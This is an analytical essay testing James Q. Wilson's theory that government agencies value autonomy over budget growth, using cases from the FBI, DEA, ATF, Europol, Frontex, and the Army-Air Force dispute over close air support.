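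An analyst can avoid this circularity by establishing the agency's core mission before looking at what officials accepted or refused. Hiring and promotion are good evidence of that mission because they show which work the agency rewards. Ellison suggests counting the staff in each profession, and one of his examples shows how that might help. In the late 1970s, economists at the Environmental Protection Agency, with support from the Carter administration, tried to replace detailed pollution rules with market incentives. The agency's lawyers objected that this would violate the legal protections in the Clean Air Act, its scientists objected on technical grounds, and the economists lost. Someone who knew beforehand which professions ran the agency could have made a decent guess at the result. Testing Wilson's claim requires similar guesses about offers of new work, made before anyone knows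 how officials will respond.

### Growth as a route to autonomy

Officials may also want a bigger budget because it makes them harder to push around. An early draft of the paper on measurement (Caughey 2009) sketches a mathematical model of this. A politician gives an agency an amount of money, *c*, which its officials can use to investigate a problem. If they investigate, they learn the truth with probability *π*, which rises with *c*, though by less with each extra dollar. The politician can then pay to distort their findings, at a cost that rises with the agency's money, the strength of its allies, and the legal protection around its decisions. More money therefore both informs officials and makes interference more expensive. The draft assumes these effects and doesn't try to solve the model, but the assumptions are reasonable. Ellison observes that few Los Angeles politicians, and few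 other water agencies, had the staff to check the technical proposals of the city's water department.

If this is right, a request for more money is poor evidence against Wilson, because officials who care only about independence would make it too. The objection has much less force when the money threatens the agency's control. An official who wants a budget for the sake of independence will turn down money that would reduce that independence overall. This is why only the shared task in the invented example, and not the exclusive one, helps to tell the two motives apart.

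A single decision may not reveal which of the two an official wants, because she may be planning years ahead. She might accept a joint programme hoping to squeeze out the partners later, or refuse one now to build a secure base from which to expand. The agency's conduct over the following years is usually enough to rule out such plans. If its leaders turn down a kind of work for decades and never come back for it, it is hard to believe that they were only waiting.

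### When Congress decides

Congress and presidents assign most tasks, so what an agency ends up doing may reveal very little about what its officials wanted. They may have fought a large programme and lost, or tried to grow and failed. Joint work may reveal just as little. Laws and executive orders call for many of the arrangements under which agencies coordinate (Congressional Research Service 2011), and an official who attends a committee because the law requires it hasn't chosen to cooperate.

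This is a good reason not to test Wilson's claim with budget totals or organisation charts. The claim is about what officials want, and the evidence for that is in their testimony and memoranda, the deals they offer other agencies, and what they do with a task once Congress has imposed it.

A more damaging version of the objection is that officials' wishes never affected the outcome, in which case Wilson could be right about them and it would hardly matter. Pinchot is one counterexample, since he won over a House whose Speaker opposed him. But he was an unusually gifted lobbyist, and most bureau chiefs might not have been able to do the same. Officials can also affect the outcome without lobbying anyone. Members of Congress who expect an agency to neglect a programme may give it to someone else from the start, which leaves no refusal for a historian to find. The refusals on record may therefore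 come mostly from cases in which Congress misjudged the agency or didn't care.

An agency's autonomy is also harder to detect once it has persuaded politicians to agree with it. After Pinchot convinced the House, its members and his foresters wanted the same thing, and an observer who arrived in 1906 might have concluded that the foresters were simply carrying out the will of Congress. Carpenter's definition of autonomy requires an agency's preferences to differ from those of politicians. Caughey and colleagues object that an agency would then lose its autonomy as soon as it persuaded the politicians. They require only that officials form their goals by a process that could have led them to disagree. This definition seems better, but to apply it a researcher has to know how officials reached their view and can't rely on open conflicts alone.

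### When agencies do cooperate

Agencies often work together, though a simple reading of Wilson implies that they wouldn't. Eugene Bardach's *Getting Agencies to Work Together* (1998) makes the fullest case that they can. Bardach examined nineteen attempts at collaboration from a range of policy fields, chosen so that some had gone much better than others. His evidence came from long interviews with the people involved. He called the potential of two or more agencies to do joint work "interagency collaborative capacity", and he believed that the public loses a good deal because managers leave it unused.

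Bardach found that agencies take a long time to build the capacity to work together. Managers have to find staff and money, set up a system for running the work, win the consent of elected officials, and get people from different agencies to trust one another. They do better when the political and financial incentives to collaborate are strong and people are fairly clear about which methods produce which results. Subirats and Gallego (2001) admired the framework in their review of Bardach's book, but worried that success might still depend on heroic managers, whom other agencies can't copy.

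Wilson's rule tells executives to be wary of joint ventures but not to refuse them all, so Bardach's cases count less against it than against the idea that agencies never share. If cooperation takes talented people years of work, wariness seems to be the norm. The part of the finding about incentives is more interesting because it suggests that officials will accept some loss of control if they get something in return, as the weak reading allows. Bardach didn't set out to measure how much they would need in return.

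Madalina Busuioc's *Friend or Foe?* (2015) offers a closer test by comparing two European Union agencies that depend on national authorities for almost everything they do. Europol collects and analyses information about serious crime from national police forces. Frontex organises joint operations at the Union's outer borders. Governments created both to deal with cross-border problems in fields where they guard their sovereignty closely, and neither agency could force national officials to help. Busuioc chose them because they were very similar but had very different experiences. She used legal and policy documents, earlier studies, and 21 interviews with people who worked in or with the agencies, including five current or former directors and deputy directors.

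National police forces sent Europol less information than it needed, made little use of its joint investigation teams, and often arranged help from abroad privately. According to a 2008 House of Lords report cited by Busuioc, up to 80 per cent of exchanges between the national liaison offices took place outside Europol's formal systems. She argues that they held back because a police force earns its reputation by closing cases at home, and a force that hands over its information may see somebody else close them. "Who is the hero in law enforcement? It's the guy who solves the case," one interviewee told her. Europol tried to win the police over by publicising its successes, but this probably made things worse, since each success suggested that Europol might take the credit for the next case too.

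Border guards cooperated with Frontex much more readily. Most of the countries involved had abolished checks at the borders between them, so a failure at the Greek frontier could lead to more asylum claims in Sweden. A joint operation brought extra people and equipment to the country under pressure, and that country's own border authority stayed in command. The visiting officers came from other national forces, not from Frontex. An official from one national authority said that Frontex was not "stealing the operation".

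Busuioc concludes that officials cooperate when it helps them do their core work and doesn't threaten their claim to be the ones who do it. This improves on Wilson's rule because we can use it to predict which partnerships officials will resist. Border guards may instead have cooperated more simply because they needed more help than the police did, but Busuioc's interviews provide some evidence against this. At the time, the Union was considering giving Frontex its own border guards, which would have left the need for help unchanged but made Frontex a competitor. National officials told her that they and their colleagues strongly opposed the idea, and one predicted that Europol's problem would become Frontex's problem.

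The study is a limited test of Wilson's claim because it covers only two cases, and much of the testimony about why police forces kept their information comes from Europol's own staff, who had reason to feel aggrieved. No one offered the police a larger budget in return for their files, so the comparison can't show whether they would have given up money to keep control. It does show that agencies can share a task to different degrees. The offers most worth examining are those in which a partner could take over the work or the credit for it.

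Cooperation can even increase an agency's autonomy. One of Ellison's seven hypotheses is that agencies more willing to work with other parts of government are more likely to keep their autonomy, which is nearly the reverse of Wilson's advice on joint ventures. Zhong's *A principal-agent analysis of inter-agency cooperation in EU border management* offers some support for this hypothesis. It finds that EU agencies that worked with one another after the 2015 migration crisis gained more room for manoeuvre than the Union's legislators had originally granted them. Accepting partners seems to have given these agencies more freedom from their political superiors. An official in Washington who did the same would be going against Wilson's advice to gain the autonomy that Wilson thought officials wanted.

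## The FBI, which avoided drug cases and fought over explosives

J. Edgar Hoover directed the FBI from 1924 until his death in 1972, and he kept its agents out of drug enforcement throughout. Some thirty-five years later, FBI agents were racing another Justice Department agency to bombing scenes so they could claim the case by arriving first. Wilson can explain both behaviors if bombings were part of the bureau's core mission and drugs were not, but we then need evidence about that mission other than the behaviors themselves.

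### Why Hoover stayed away from drugs

Wilson advised Clarence Kelley, the FBI's director from 1973 to 1978, and The New York Sun's *James Q. Wilson Offers Warning On Mueller & Co* notes that his book *The Investigators* draws partly on that experience. A typical FBI case began with a victim, as in a bank robbery or a child's kidnapping, and agents set out to find the culprit. Nobody who buys heroin reports the sale, so agents of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had to arrange a crime they could witness, usually by posing as buyers and relying on an informant to introduce them. According to Kirkus Reviews' 1978 review of *The Investigators*, critics complained that this method caught small dealers and left the wholesalers alone.

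Drug work also put agents close to criminals with a lot of cash. Kirkus lists Hoover's wish to keep his men from temptation among the motives Wilson found for the bureau's choice of cases. Hoover had reason to worry, since a grand jury found in 1930 that federal narcotics agents in New York had falsified their records to take credit for arrests by the city police, and that some of them were involved with traffickers. The head of the Narcotics Division resigned during the scandal, according to a history in the Schaffer Online Library of Drug Policy.

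To Wilson, the fear of corruption was also a fear of losing autonomy. He wrote in *The Investigators* that an agency wins autonomy by gaining so much goodwill and prestige that its critics suffer for attacking it. He thought the FBI had enjoyed an "almost unparalleled" degree of autonomy for much of its history. A few dozen bribed agents could have ended that. This explanation has little to do with rival agencies. The 1978 definition of autonomy, which The New York Sun quotes, covers only independence from groups with authority over the agency.

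In davekasten's paraphrase of *Bureaucracy*, FBI officials also saw no way to "solve" drug trafficking as they could solve a kidnapping, so they didn't want money for narcotics work. A kidnapping case is over, and the bureau gets the credit, once agents bring the child home and arrest the kidnapper, but after they arrest a dealer, someone else soon takes over his customers.

But drug work produces many arrests, which are easy to count. The DEA set arrest goals for its regions until 1982. Hoover was famous for presenting Congress with totals of convictions and recovered cars alongside his budget request each year, and drug arrests would have increased those totals. It is odd that he avoided drug cases if he mainly wanted a bigger budget.

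Hoover's reluctance to take on drug cases is well attested, but the amount of funding the FBI turned down is not, and davekasten gives neither a sum nor a date for it. Until 1968 the main federal drug agency belonged to the Treasury, so Hoover couldn't have acquired its work just by asking the attorney general.

### How the FBI came to investigate drugs

President Nixon created the DEA in July 1973 by merging the Justice Department's drug bureau with several smaller offices and about 500 drug investigators from the Customs Service. It began with roughly 1,470 agents. Hoover had been dead for a year and could no longer object to giving the work to the FBI, but Nixon chose a separate agency. Because the decision was Nixon's, it is weak evidence of what FBI officials wanted.

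Later in the decade the FBI and the DEA tried joint task forces. *FBI-DEA Task Forces*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, says an internal FBI evaluation judged formal joint operations ineffective because the agencies' different ways of investigating kept causing disagreements between their agents. In 1979, seven years after Hoover's death, the DEA's administrator told Congress that he and the FBI's director both preferred informal working relationships. This is what one would expect from Wilson's warning about joint ventures.

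Meanwhile, FBI agents were starting to work rather like drug agents. According to an abstract in the National Criminal Justice Reference Service library, the bureau played down routine crimes such as car theft and gave priority to organised crime, white-collar crime and foreign spies. Field offices had been set up to respond to victims' reports, but most squads now had to pick out suspected conspirators and watch them closely. Congress's pressure for such cases also led the bureau to use more undercover operations.

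In June 1981 Attorney General William French Smith told the FBI and the DEA to work together and put an FBI executive, Francis Mullen, in charge of the DEA. He made the arrangement permanent in January 1982. Giuliani, then the Justice Department's third-ranking official, explained it to a House committee that March in *Coordination Between the Drug Enforcement Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation*. The FBI received jurisdiction over drug crimes alongside the DEA, and the DEA's administrator would report to the department through the FBI's director. Giuliani told the committee that about a quarter of the FBI's organised-crime and public-corruption investigations already involved drug trafficking.

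The terms suited the FBI. Its agents were to concentrate on drug cases involving organised crime, motorcycle gangs, money and corruption, the cases most like its existing work. It had offices in about 500 places and 1,200 agents trained in accounting. The DEA kept foreign investigations, the regulation of legal drugs and relations with local police. Giuliani assured the committee that the FBI would supplement the DEA and not supplant it, but some DEA managers may have doubted this. The DEA's *Drug Enforcement Administration History 1980-1985* (2021) records that several DEA executives had to move to other posts to make room for FBI managers. Mullen also abolished the DEA's arrest goals, required new agents to have degrees, and replaced the regional offices with a centralised structure modelled on the FBI's.

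The same history describes resources growing "from 1,900 agents to almost 10,000". This is misleading, because the larger figure must include nearly every FBI agent, whatever they worked on. The count of cases is more useful. Smith (1983), in *Remarks of William French Smith on March 21, 1983*, reported that the FBI had only a few specifically drug-related investigations under way before the change and over 1,200 by the beginning of March 1983. In one early push in Miami, the FBI added 43 agents and the DEA added 20.

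A committee of senior Justice Department officials had considered merging the FBI and the DEA in 1981 and decided against it. Vice President Al Gore's review of government performance revived the idea in 1993, proposing to move the DEA into the FBI. Louis Freeh, the FBI's new director, favoured the merger, which would have given the bureau all of the drug work that Hoover had refused to take on. The DEA's leaders opposed it. Attorney General Janet Reno rejected the merger that October and instead gave Freeh a role in coordinating the department's investigative agencies.

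That willingness didn't make drugs a priority. After the attacks of September 2001 the FBI needed people for counterterrorism, and in May 2002 its director, Robert Mueller, announced the transfer of 518 agents from criminal work, about 400 of them from drug cases. R Street Institute's *Understanding Federal Law Enforcement in the United States Part 6* notes that the bureau still shares jurisdiction over drug crimes with the DEA. Mueller could move the agents fairly safely because the DEA could carry on the work, so his choice doesn't prove that FBI staff disliked drug cases.

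### Two claims to the same bomb

The FBI competed over explosives cases with the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which belonged to the Treasury until Congress moved it to the Justice Department in 2003. *Explosives Investigation Coordination* (2009), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, traces the dispute to differences in how the agencies defined a case. ATF agents claimed a bombing because of the device, whatever the bomber's motive. FBI agents treated a bomb as one of many weapons and claimed the case if the motive was terrorism or if the underlying crime, such as bank robbery, fell under FBI jurisdiction. Both agencies could therefore claim many of the same bombings.

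When the agencies were in different departments, they divided the work largely by place. Under a 1973 agreement, ATF investigated bombings of shops, warehouses and Treasury buildings, and the FBI investigated those of most other federal buildings, along with any attack that looked like terrorism from the start. In 2000, ten senior field managers, five from each agency, proposed running some investigations "50/50", including those of bombings at churches and universities, but nobody put the proposal into effect.

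Within about two months of ATF joining the Justice Department, its officials proposed to take over the publishing and information work of the FBI's Bomb Data Center and to coordinate the department's response at every explosives scene, including terrorist attacks. In 2004 Attorney General John Ashcroft asked a group of senior officials, chaired by ATF, to settle the matter. The FBI's representatives disagreed with the group's report and submitted their own.

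Ashcroft then gave ATF control of all explosives investigations except those involving terrorism and those in which the FBI had "traditionally" exercised jurisdiction. The exceptions were so broad that either agency could claim almost any case. That year FBI agents in Dodge City, Kansas, spent several hours investigating pipe bombs connected with a domestic dispute before anyone told ATF. The local federal prosecutor asked Washington what Ashcroft's order meant. The deputy attorney general's office replied that ATF had jurisdiction by default until someone established a link to terrorism, but it never sent this answer to the FBI, ATF or other prosecutors. A 2008 agreement required agents to investigate jointly while the motive was unclear.

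### What the auditors found

The audit covered October 2002 to April 2009. The auditors interviewed more than 100 employees of the two agencies at headquarters and in eight field locations, and examined case records, training and databases. They also surveyed the agencies' field managers and explosives specialists and the commanders of 470 state and local bomb squads. Response rates ranged from 51 to 72 per cent across these groups. People who had been in disputes may have been more likely to reply, so the figures for disputes could be somewhat high.

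One question asked which agency should lead, under the 2008 agreement, when nobody yet knew whether a bombing was terrorism. These were the specialists' main answers:

| Who leads while the motive is unclear | ATF specialists | FBI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| The FBI, until agents rule out terrorism | 4% | 46% |
| ATF, until agents establish terrorism or another FBI crime | 40% | 2% |
| Both agencies jointly | 31% | 24% |
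| Local heads of the two agencies decide case by case | 20% | 16% |

The largest group in each agency thought their own agency was in charge. The FBI's manual didn't resolve this, because it still used the language of the 1973 agreement and didn't mention Ashcroft's order. It also instructed agents to notify headquarters at once if ATF tried to "infringe" on the FBI's jurisdiction over train wrecks.

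A third of ATF's specialists and 40 per cent of the FBI's had been involved in a dispute with the other agency during the previous two fiscal years. Some squad managers admitted that they hurried to scenes because the agency in possession had the stronger claim to the case. In 2005 ATF agents were the first to reach burned houses at Lake Sammamish, near Seattle, and sent a banner from a radical environmental group to ATF's laboratory in California. FBI agents said that the banner made the fire domestic terrorism, took over the case, and had an agent fly to California to collect the banner for the FBI's own laboratory. The following year, after an explosion in Texas City that turned out not to be terrorism, the FBI threatened to arrest an ATF specialist who wanted to search the scene again, according to ATF.

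The specialists had a low opinion of one another. Only 9 per cent of ATF's respondents and 13 per cent of the FBI's agreed that the other agency brought important expertise. Among local bomb squads, who had worked with both, 77 per cent said this of ATF and 72 per cent of the FBI. These high ratings from outsiders make it hard to attribute the agents' contempt to incompetence at the other agency.

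But the auditors called disputes over which agency should lead relatively infrequent, and only 14 per cent of the bomb squad commanders reported seeing one in the two years. Among the agencies' field managers, 82 per cent said the agencies worked together very well or generally well. The agents could cooperate when it was clear whose case it was. After a bombing at the federal courthouse in San Diego in May 2008, ATF supported the FBI without argument because an attack on a federal building was plainly the FBI's case.

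Both agencies also paid for much of the same equipment and training. ATF had three laboratories that examined explosives evidence and the FBI had one. Ashcroft's order had called for a board to recommend how to use the laboratories. The board met in 2004 but had produced no report five years later.

The two agencies also duplicated each other's training. The FBI opened a $23 million school for bomb technicians at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama in 2004. ATF then spent $28.5 million on building its own training centre at the same arsenal and asked for another $41.6 million. The auditors found the agencies' courses on investigating a blast essentially the same, yet 92 per cent of FBI specialists and 83 per cent of ATF's rarely or never coordinated them. Meanwhile, more than half of ATF's 241 certified explosives specialists had missed their periodic recertification, and in 2008 the agency ran only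 one of the five or six courses it needed to catch up.

Ashcroft had also ordered the agencies to report all explosives incidents to one database run by ATF. The FBI handed over its old records in 2004 and then reported nothing for the rest of the period, although its agents logged 4,454 incidents in an internal system between 2004 and 2008. FBI managers said they used this system only to allocate resources and assess staff. An official in the department's information office called a proposal to make all the databases searchable together "a fabulous idea that will never work", because the agencies wouldn't want to lose physical control of their information.

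Turf can't fully explain the missing reports, because ATF neglected its own database too. Its staff opened 819 explosives cases between March and June 2008 and reported only 248 of them. Local bomb squads complained that the system was slow and awkward. Filing a report took twelve screens, while the FBI's old system had needed only a fax.

### What came of the recommendations

The Inspector General made fifteen recommendations. The most important was that the department name one lead agency for each type of explosives crime, replace all the earlier agreements, and set up a formal way to resolve disputes. Others were for common training standards and proper use of the database. In a joint statement released by ATF, the two agencies agreed that they needed to share information better and train their people adequately.

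In August 2010 the acting deputy attorney general, Gary Grindler, met the heads of both agencies and then decided which would lead explosives investigations. The FBI would lead those with a credible link to terrorism, foreign or domestic, and ATF would lead the rest. ATF had asked to lead domestic terrorism cases but was refused, according to Talking Points Memo's *Top DOJ Official Tells ATF, FBI to End Turf Wars*. Grindler also ordered a joint training plan by 1 November. One ATF agent called his memo "very disheartening", in a Washington Post report summarised by Lengel (2010). Other ATF officials seem to have been willing to give up terrorism cases. Earlier that year one of them had admitted that the agency had a period of "terrorism envy" after September 2001, and said that it did more good against violent crime.

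The early results were mixed. In February 2011 the acting Inspector General still cited the two agencies' explosives work as an example of poor coordination, The Washington Times (2011) reported, but she was relying on the 2009 audit. Two months later GAO's *Law Enforcement Coordination* found that over a third of the Justice Department agents it surveyed had disagreed with another agency in the department about roles in the past five years. Most of that period preceded Grindler's memo, so the figure can't show whether he succeeded. The department said his protocol had already brought "unprecedented cooperation". But only 45 per cent of FBI agents in the survey were "very clear" about the bureau's role in explosives cases, according to Talking Points Memo's *Federal Agents Say Turf Wars Have Negatively Affected Investigations*.

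Nobody seems to have repeated the 2009 survey, so it is hard to know whether agents still race to crime scenes. The FBI's and ATF's legal authority still overlaps. In 2025 the department's leaders proposed merging ATF with the DEA, which would have left the FBI with a larger rival, but R Street Institute's *Understanding Federal Law Enforcement in the United States Part 5* (2026) still treats ATF as a separate agency.

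### Drugs and explosives against the predictions

The FBI's staffing in 2009 shows its core mission better than anything its officials said during the quarrel. It had 174 bomb technicians, only 30 of whom did that work full time, but 2,530 people working full time on its Joint Terrorism Task Forces. ATF, a much smaller agency, had 241 certified explosives specialists, and explosives were central to its work. The FBI's core mission by then was counterterrorism, and its agents fought for bombing cases largely because a bombing might be terrorism.

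| Episode | Type of task for the FBI | Wilson's prediction | Growth prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs under Hoover | Not core, shared | Avoid | Seek | Avoided |
| Drugs in 1982 | Partly core by then, shared | Want a clearly bounded part | Want the largest part | Took the cases nearest its own work, and supervised the DEA |
| Merger plan of 1993 | Partly core, no rival | Seek | Seek | Director in favour, attorney general against |
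| Bombings that might be terrorism | Core, shared | Fight for control | Fight for control | Fought |

Only the first row separates the two views, and it favours Wilson. The 2010 settlement of the explosives dispute might have been a better test than the dispute itself. Both agencies accepted that few explosives incidents involve terrorism, so the FBI ended up with few cases but a clear boundary, as Wilson would expect. But Grindler imposed the boundary, and funding after 2001 went to terrorism work, so the FBI may not have been choosing autonomy over size.

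The FBI's caseload doesn't quite fit Wilson's claim. The audit estimated that the bureau handled about 590 explosives-related cases a year, and ATF's records show that the FBI referred only about 26 to it. If FBI officials cared only about terrorism, they could have handed over many more. Some of the cases they kept will have been bank robberies and other crimes already under the FBI's jurisdiction, but probably not all.

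### Hoover's caution, attorneys general and budgets

Perhaps Hoover was just cautious. *Insights into J. Edgar Hoover's Role*, a study of the administrative files of the FBI's wartime intelligence service in Latin America, argues that historians have exaggerated how much he wanted the work abroad that President Roosevelt gave him between 1940 and 1942. If the study is right, Hoover was wary of other new fields besides drugs. His defence of the FBI's Latin American work against the OSS would then be better evidence that he guarded the tasks he already had than that he sought new ones.

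General caution doesn't explain Hoover's whole career, though. In the 1930s his bureau took on kidnappers and armed bank robbers, which was dangerous and often embarrassing work, and it grew from a few hundred agents to more than eight thousand by the time he died. The failed task forces of the 1970s suggest that the resistance to drug work didn't depend on him alone. But Hoover had hired or promoted most of the senior people he left behind, so his caution may have become the bureau's habit. In that case, Wilson's theory explains why the FBI kept a mission that came from Hoover's personality.

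Orders from attorneys general explain the 1982 change better than anything the FBI wanted. Smith acted on a committee's advice, and *Drug Abuse, Drug Trafficking, & Organized Crime* (1986), by the President's Commission on Organized Crime, called the result a major policy shift. The surge to 1,200 investigations therefore isn't evidence that FBI officials had come to want drug work for its own sake or for its budget. They may have, but Giuliani testified about the department's reasons, not theirs.

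On explosives, an attorney general's order had much less effect. Ashcroft told the agencies to merge their databases and consolidate their explosives training, and five years later they had done neither properly. His wording and weak supervision were partly to blame. Four people served as deputy attorney general between 2004 and 2009, and officials told the auditors that interest from that office faded after James Comey left it in 2005. The agencies' preferences mattered most when no senior official was supervising them. Still, the episode is hard to reconcile with the view that agencies simply do what their political superiors decide.

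Budget motives explain the two training centres at Redstone Arsenal fairly well, since each agency got new buildings out of the rivalry. Congress also contributed, because a conference committee had directed ATF to plan a permanent site near similar facilities. But having its own school also makes an agency more independent. After a 2008 dispute in Maryland over how to dismantle pipe bombs, the FBI barred ATF's bomb technicians from its training.

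The database is harder to explain with the growth hypothesis. FBI agents did not send ATF copies of their incident reports, even though doing so would have lost the FBI no money and fuller national figures might even have helped it argue for more. The two agencies were just as reluctant to join each other's task forces. ATF had only 30 agents working full time on the FBI's 106 terrorism task forces, which ATF managers attributed to a lack of staff. None of the seven ATF task force members the auditors interviewed was working on explosives at the time. FBI officials declined to assign anyone full time to ATF's arson and explosives task forces because so few of the cases interested them.

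## The Air Force, the Army and the division of military aircraft

The FBI and ATF quarrelled over cases that either could have handled. The US Army and Air Force have a more awkward problem with close air support, which means air attacks on enemies near friendly troops. The Army needs this support, but since the late 1940s the Air Force has been responsible for supplying it, with its own pilots and budget. The two services have argued ever since about which aircraft each may fly. Several times they settled by dividing up types of aircraft, so we can see what each side was ready to give up more easily than in the FBI's case.

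### Flying artillery

In close air support, the target is so near friendly soldiers that the pilot has to fit each attack to their fire and movement. Someone on the ground tells the pilot where the soldiers are, and a mistake can kill them. The pilot therefore works to an Army commander's plan. In *REDUCED TO ESSENTIALS, THE DOCTRINE DEBATE…*, McPeak, a former Air Force chief of staff, recalls that the Army thought of this work as a kind of flying artillery and seemed to want an air-ground team like the Marines'.

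Airmen had left the Army in 1947 partly to escape that role. Their case for a separate service rested on strategic bombing, in which airmen choose targets far behind the front and attack them according to their own plan. Promotions reflected this. All three chiefs of staff between 1961 and 1973 had held senior posts in Strategic Air Command, the nuclear bomber force. Fighter pilots held the job from 1982 to 2008. The old resentment persisted into the 1990s, when Air Force staff officers formally objected to a paper from the military's Middle East command that gave land forces the decisive part in war. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Duel of Doctrines* calls this the first clear signal that the Air Force would no longer agree to always act as a support arm.

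### Key West and the weight limits

In March 1948 James Forrestal, the first secretary of defense, took the service chiefs to Key West, Florida, for four days to settle each service's duties. Agreement had stalled over whether the Navy's carriers could take part in strategic bombing and who should run air defence on land. Wolf (1987), in *The United States Air Force*, reprints the result. Each service received primary functions, for which it was responsible, and collateral functions, in which it helped another service. The Air Force got strategic air warfare, air defence, and the duty to give the Army close support and transport. The Navy and the Marines kept substantial air forces. The Army kept only aviation that was "organic" to it, a term from the National Security Act of 1947 that nobody had defined.

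Under the Key West agreement, a service could cite a collateral function to support forces it had already asked for, but not to ask for more. Officials who cared only about budgets would therefore have had little reason to fight over collateral functions, yet some did. The agreement let the Air Force lay mines from the air as a collateral function. Decades later, a retired admiral, Thor Hansen, testified about a project that could have assigned B-52 bombers to mine sea lanes in wartime. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon's Constant War--for Turf*, the Navy had let him know that it did not like his helping the Air Force gain Navy turf.

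Forrestal's successor, Louis Johnson, said in 1949 that the services disagreed primarily over the division of funds, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Establishment*. Johnson was cutting the defence budget at the time, so one service's gain had to come out of another's share, and he was well placed to know what the chiefs complained about.

Meanwhile the Army and the Air Force tried three times in four years to define "organic":

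| Agreement | Army aeroplanes | Army helicopters | Depth of the combat zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | Up to 2,500 pounds | Up to 4,000 pounds | Not part of the formula |
| 1951 | No weight limit, but only for listed uses | No weight limit, but only for listed uses | 50 to 70 miles |
| 1952 | Up to 5,000 pounds empty, for listed uses | No weight limit, but only for listed uses | 50 to 100 miles |

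The listed uses included observation, carrying messages, and moving small units and supplies within the combat zone. The 1952 memorandum added the evacuation of wounded soldiers. Both later agreements barred the Army from duplicating the Air Force's close support, whether by aeroplane or helicopter.

The Army kept buying more and larger helicopters anyway. Wolf writes that the prevailing attitude in the Air Force was to let this happen, because the service was busy acquiring nuclear weapons for both its tactical and strategic forces. Wilson would expect officials to treat a task at the edge of their mission this way. But the Eisenhower administration soon put much of its defence money into nuclear air power, so a service that wanted the biggest budget would have made the same choice.

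It is harder to explain why the Air Force insisted on keeping the Army out of close support when it was neglecting that work itself. Wilson's rule about distant tasks implies that Air Force leaders should have been glad to hand it over. But the Army would have needed its own armed aeroplanes and pilots to do the work, and Congress would then have had two land-based air forces to choose between.

### Transports for helicopters

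By the early 1960s the Army was flying the Caribou, a two-engined transport that weighed about 18,000 pounds empty, more than three times the 1952 limit. The Army also wanted to carry infantry into battle by helicopter. In August 1962 an officer drafted the *Aviation Position Paper for Cyrus Vance*, who was then the Army's civilian head. The officer recalls that the Air Force opposed the Army having large numbers of helicopters and was sending its own slow, low-flying aircraft to Vietnam. He was a party to the dispute, but his main point isn't contested.

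On 6 April 1966 the Army chief of staff, Harold Johnson, and the Air Force chief of staff, John McConnell, signed an agreement. The Army agreed to give the Air Force its roughly 140 Caribou transport aeroplanes and gave up any claim to future aeroplanes designed for transport within a theatre of war. The Air Force gave up its claim to the helicopters that moved, supplied and gave fire support to Army troops, but kept some helicopters for rescue and special operations.

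| | Gave up | Gained |
|---|---|---|
| Army | Its transport aeroplanes, with their crews' work and running costs | Control of most battlefield helicopters, including armed ones |
| Air Force | Its objection to a large Army helicopter fleet, and any hope of running one | Control of transport aeroplanes, and the cost of flying them |

The agreement gave the Army both autonomy and size. The Army lost a modest fleet and went on to buy thousands of helicopters, so a general who cared only about size would also have signed. McConnell's decision is better evidence for Wilson. He gave up a claim to the fastest-growing part of military aviation in return for a small fleet of slow transports and an assurance that the Army would not build a rival one. But the Army was already using its helicopters in combat by then, so McConnell may simply have given up a claim he was likely to lose while he could still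 get something for it.

The agreement divided aircraft rather than tasks, so both services could attack the same enemy in front of the same troops. By the mid-1970s, Wolf notes, Army helicopters supplied much of the Army's close air support, and Army doctrine got around the old prohibitions by treating this as different from what the Air Force did. When Congress asked about the duplication, the services explained the slight differences between the two kinds of support in a joint letter of September 1975. They had argued over the boundary for a quarter of a century, but were now defending it together against Congress, which might have moved it.

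Nobody had settled how much close air support the Air Force owed the Army. Buhrow, an Air Force colonel studying at the Army's war college, asked in *Close Air Support Requirements* (1971) which service should determine the quantity and quality that the Army required, after reports that the Air Force had been unable to provide enough. Army officers could ask for any amount, since the Air Force paid, and an Air Force general who bought attack aircraft had less to spend on fighters. These incentives alone would produce a good deal of neglect, even if airmen had no feelings about their identity.

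### Less money and more freedom under Laird

Halperin and Wilson both thought that the armed services would accept less money in exchange for more control, but davekasten's review of Wilson gives no figures. The closest thing to a test with figures is a comparison of two secretaries of defense, Robert McNamara (1961–68) and Melvin Laird (1969–73).

Before McNamara, each service had a fixed limit on its dollars and manpower but could largely decide which threats mattered and how to meet them, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Removing the Pentagon's Perverse Budget Incentives*. McNamara reversed this arrangement. *The History of the Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1947–1961* notes that the defence budget grew during his tenure, although he meant his reforms to save money in the long run. Spending rose from about $50 billion in 1961 to about $82 billion in 1968, mostly because of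 Vietnam. In return, the services had to justify their weapons to civilian analysts, who compared the services' proposals.

The number of supervisors rose as well. The Heritage Foundation's *For Real, Effective Military Reform* counts about 30,000 people in the secretary's office and its central agencies in June 1962 and more than 84,000 in December 1967. Some of the increase came from new agencies that took over routine work, such as buying supplies, from the services. *Civilian Control* notes that the services had enjoyed independence until then. Anyone who valued that independence would probably have disliked the growth even so, and many senior officers detested McNamara.

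Laird gave much of the control back. The Department of Defense's official history records that he, his predecessor Clark Clifford and his successor Elliot Richardson each reduced the central office's say over force structure (the number and kinds of units). The services' resources shrank over the same period. By 1973 military manpower was a third lower than in 1968. Another chapter of the history puts the spending proposed for 1974 at about the 1968 level, but consumer prices had risen by more than a quarter in between, so the same dollars bought much less. Officers nevertheless got on far better with Laird.

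This is decent evidence that officers don't judge a secretary by the budget alone, but it doesn't show that anyone chose a smaller budget. Nixon was withdrawing from Vietnam and Congress wanted savings, so cuts were coming whoever ran the Pentagon, and officers may have liked Laird partly because they thought he was protecting them from deeper ones. The desire for autonomy is also hard to separate from the desire for a larger budget. The same Heritage paper that describes the freedom of the 1950s argues that services try to maximise their budgets because a new weapon secures the future role of the service that has it.

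### The F-111

McNamara also forced two services into the kind of joint venture that Wilson says agency executives avoid. In 1961 the Air Force wanted a fighter-bomber that could fly fast at low level under enemy radar. The Navy wanted a fighter that could circle for hours above the fleet, carrying long-range missiles. McNamara ordered them to develop one aircraft, later called the F-111, for both jobs, and expected this to save about $1 billion. The services' evaluators preferred Boeing's design, but McNamara chose General Dynamics' design, largely because its Air Force and Navy versions shared more parts.

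The Navy's version was much too heavy to operate comfortably from carriers. In 1968 a senior admiral told a Senate committee that no engine would make it a fighter. Congress stopped funding it, and the Navy later bought its own fighter, the F-14. The Air Force flew its version into the 1990s.

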